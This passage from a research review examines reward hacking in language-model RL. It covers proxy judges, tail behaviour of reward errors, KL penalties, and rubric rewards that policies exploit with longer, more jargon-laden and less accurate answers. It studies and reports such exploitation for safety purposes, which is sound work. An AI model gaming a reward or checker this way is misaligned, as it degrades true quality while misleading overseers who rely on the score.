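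Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using language models as judges that compare two short stories. Their gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly.

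On human-written stories, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the gold judge more often than direct-answer judges did. But policies trained with direct-answer judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct-answer judge peaked at 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. On the usual scale for such ratings, the best version of that second policy would beat its last about 85% of the time. A reasoning judge from partway through training (79.2% accuracy) also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge (82.3%).

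Accuracy on ordinary examples was therefore a poor guide to how well a proxy held up under optimization. Cross and colleagues' thin-spike proxies are an extreme case. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain, because the gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it may share preferences with the judges that did better. A different, larger judge compared the two kinds of policy and preferred the stories from the direct-answer side in only 42 of 80 cases.

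More optimization still helped in some of these runs. Weakening the pull towards the reference model by a factor of 50 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures the accuracy of a legal reasoning model instead of using a gold model. After the model was trained on a proxy reward, its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and 4 right that it had answered incorrectly. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and more legal jargon.

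The log from early in that training shows how easily a small KL figure can be mistaken for a sign of safety. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose from 0.001 to only 0.007 nats. If these figures covered whole answers, then by the bound for a quantity between 0 and 1, √(KL/2), accuracy could differ by at most 8 points between the two steps. Either the small sample exaggerates the fall or, more likely, the logged figure is an average per token.

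### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues' theorems depend on the tail of the error X, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers measured the tail of the reward U instead. A light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, because otherwise heavy tails in V and X would have to cancel.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one from the OpenAssistant project with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that the language model Llama 7B-chat had written. The researchers compared the sorted rewards with normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages how far the largest values lie above a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. For a power law, the estimate settles at a constant as the cutoff moves.

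The OpenAssistant rewards looked approximately normal, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, because a language model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the paper also reports a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's reward. The best sequence it found scored 2.24 but was extremely improbable, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or about 13.35 nats, and would gain only about 0.026 points of reward. (The paper prints the average reward under Llama as +0.33, which would make the gain 0.019, but its own total requires −0.33.) With the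 same divergence, developers could keep the best of 630,000 responses from Llama, which would gain far more reward.

Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that, across several prompts and models, the bulk of the reward distribution is often skewed, while the upper tail is close to a truncated normal. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

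Tail measurements are easy to get wrong, however. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores instead of rewards. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier with 2,000 prompts, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000. The scores also seemed heavy-tailed because they could not exceed 1 and piled up near that limit, but they looked light-tailed after a transformation removed the limit. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in the way Zhou's protocol requires.

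A sample also can't reveal a heavy tail if the responses that form it are too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose rewards are normal except that one response in a million scores 10,000. A sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of containing no such response, in which case its rewards would look light-tailed. Yet a policy could produce these responses 1% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, which would add 100 points to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues' search is some evidence that Starling has no such tail, but they acknowledge that it covered only a small part of the possible sequences. The rewards in these experiments also all come from models that score text, and an agent whose reward is profit, for example, could face a much heavier tail.

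Zhang and colleagues tested the heavy-tailed case. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on a small proxy and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To make the tail heavier without changing how the proxy ranks responses, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose order-2 member is ln(1 + chi-squared divergence), the gold score usually rose and levelled off.

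The tail theorems suggest this pattern, but the test also makes the penalty much weaker relative to the reward. At a power of 8, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 while β stays at 1. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between the penalties when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, which made the rewards heavier-tailed without any transformation.

### Why V falls when the tails are light

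If reward models have light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem seems to imply that V should keep rising as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues derive a similar prediction for independent noise that is normal or tightly bounded, but in their experiments the gold score eventually fell.

Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and utility are dependent. Responses with a large error may activate features in the proxy that people dislike, so the optimizer finds high error and low utility together. They also consider it possible that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't.

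Only some kinds of dependence between U and V would produce the observed curve. In the jointly normal case from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, V changes at a constant rate as the score threshold rises, so it can't rise and then fall. For V to do that, the relation between U and V has to change as the threshold rises, as in extremal Goodhart.

A small example reproduces the curve. Let L be the length of a response in standard deviations from the average, and suppose it is normal under the base policy. The proxy rewards length, so U = L. People like somewhat longer answers but not very long ones, so V = L − 0.2L². The error is 0.2L², which is light-tailed because its tail is exponential. The policy that raises average length by m with the least KL divergence from the base policy has a divergence of m²/2 nats and changes average V by m − 0.2m².

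| Rise in the proxy U | KL divergence (nats) | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 18.0 | −1.20 |

The change in V is d × (1.41 − 0.4d), where d is the square root of the divergence. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted. They attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart and mention seeing overlong answers as a problem in other experiments. The example shows only that dependence can produce such a curve, since many other features could take the place of length.

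The effect of a proxy's errors depends on which responses it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the ranking of the best responses with proxies that reverse the ranking of the worst. When a proxy misranks the best responses, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks high-quality responses correctly is good enough to guide training.

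The curve can also take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Rewards that name some qualities and not others

Training on rubrics comes closest to a direct test of the results on omitted attributes. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, such as the facts a good answer should mention. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Any quality the rubric doesn't mention is an omitted attribute.

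Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. They separated errors in checking answers against the rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. To measure the checking errors, they compared the checker's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak checker, the training reward kept rising while the reward based on the three models' verdicts levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

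The strong checker did not remove the second problem. In medicine, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their ratings on a 1-to-7 scale changed as follows.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
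| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including specified content, and less than 9% went to verifying correctness or ruling out unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

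The direction of these changes fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but they are much smaller than in the limit it describes, where each omitted quality would have a rating near 1. Training stopped after a fixed number of steps, far from any final state. The exchange argument applies most clearly to conciseness, because adding text makes room for more criteria. It applies less clearly to factual correctness, because a false claim doesn't score higher than a true one, though adding claims may be easier for a policy than adding only true ones.

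Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once, and their evidence about the cause is correlational. The judges were again models instead of people. In science, overall quality fell by only 0.31 points with the strong checker, compared with 1.65 with the weak one.

A quality can also suffer when a rubric names it but gives it little weight, which makes the reward a tradeoff proxy. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style. While the total score rose, the communication style score stagnated and the score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. The groups that rose carried much more weight than those that stagnated or fell.

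They then changed the reward so that each group counted equally, however many criteria it had. The total rubric score grew about as fast as before, so the change did not simply weaken the optimization. On a separate chat benchmark that relies on model-based judgments, the average win rate late in training was 72.5%, compared with 67.4% under the original weights and 61.8% before training, so even the badly weighted rubric improved the model by this measure. In medicine, where the rubrics already spread their weight more evenly, equal weighting did about as well as randomly dropping some of the criteria.

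Reweighting can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions, and a single prompt's rubric covered only two to five groups. For chat answers, Xia and colleagues therefore added a general preference model's score, after removing the part the rubric already explained. This did better than either reward alone or a simple combination of the two. The method works only if the preference model responds to what the rubric leaves out.
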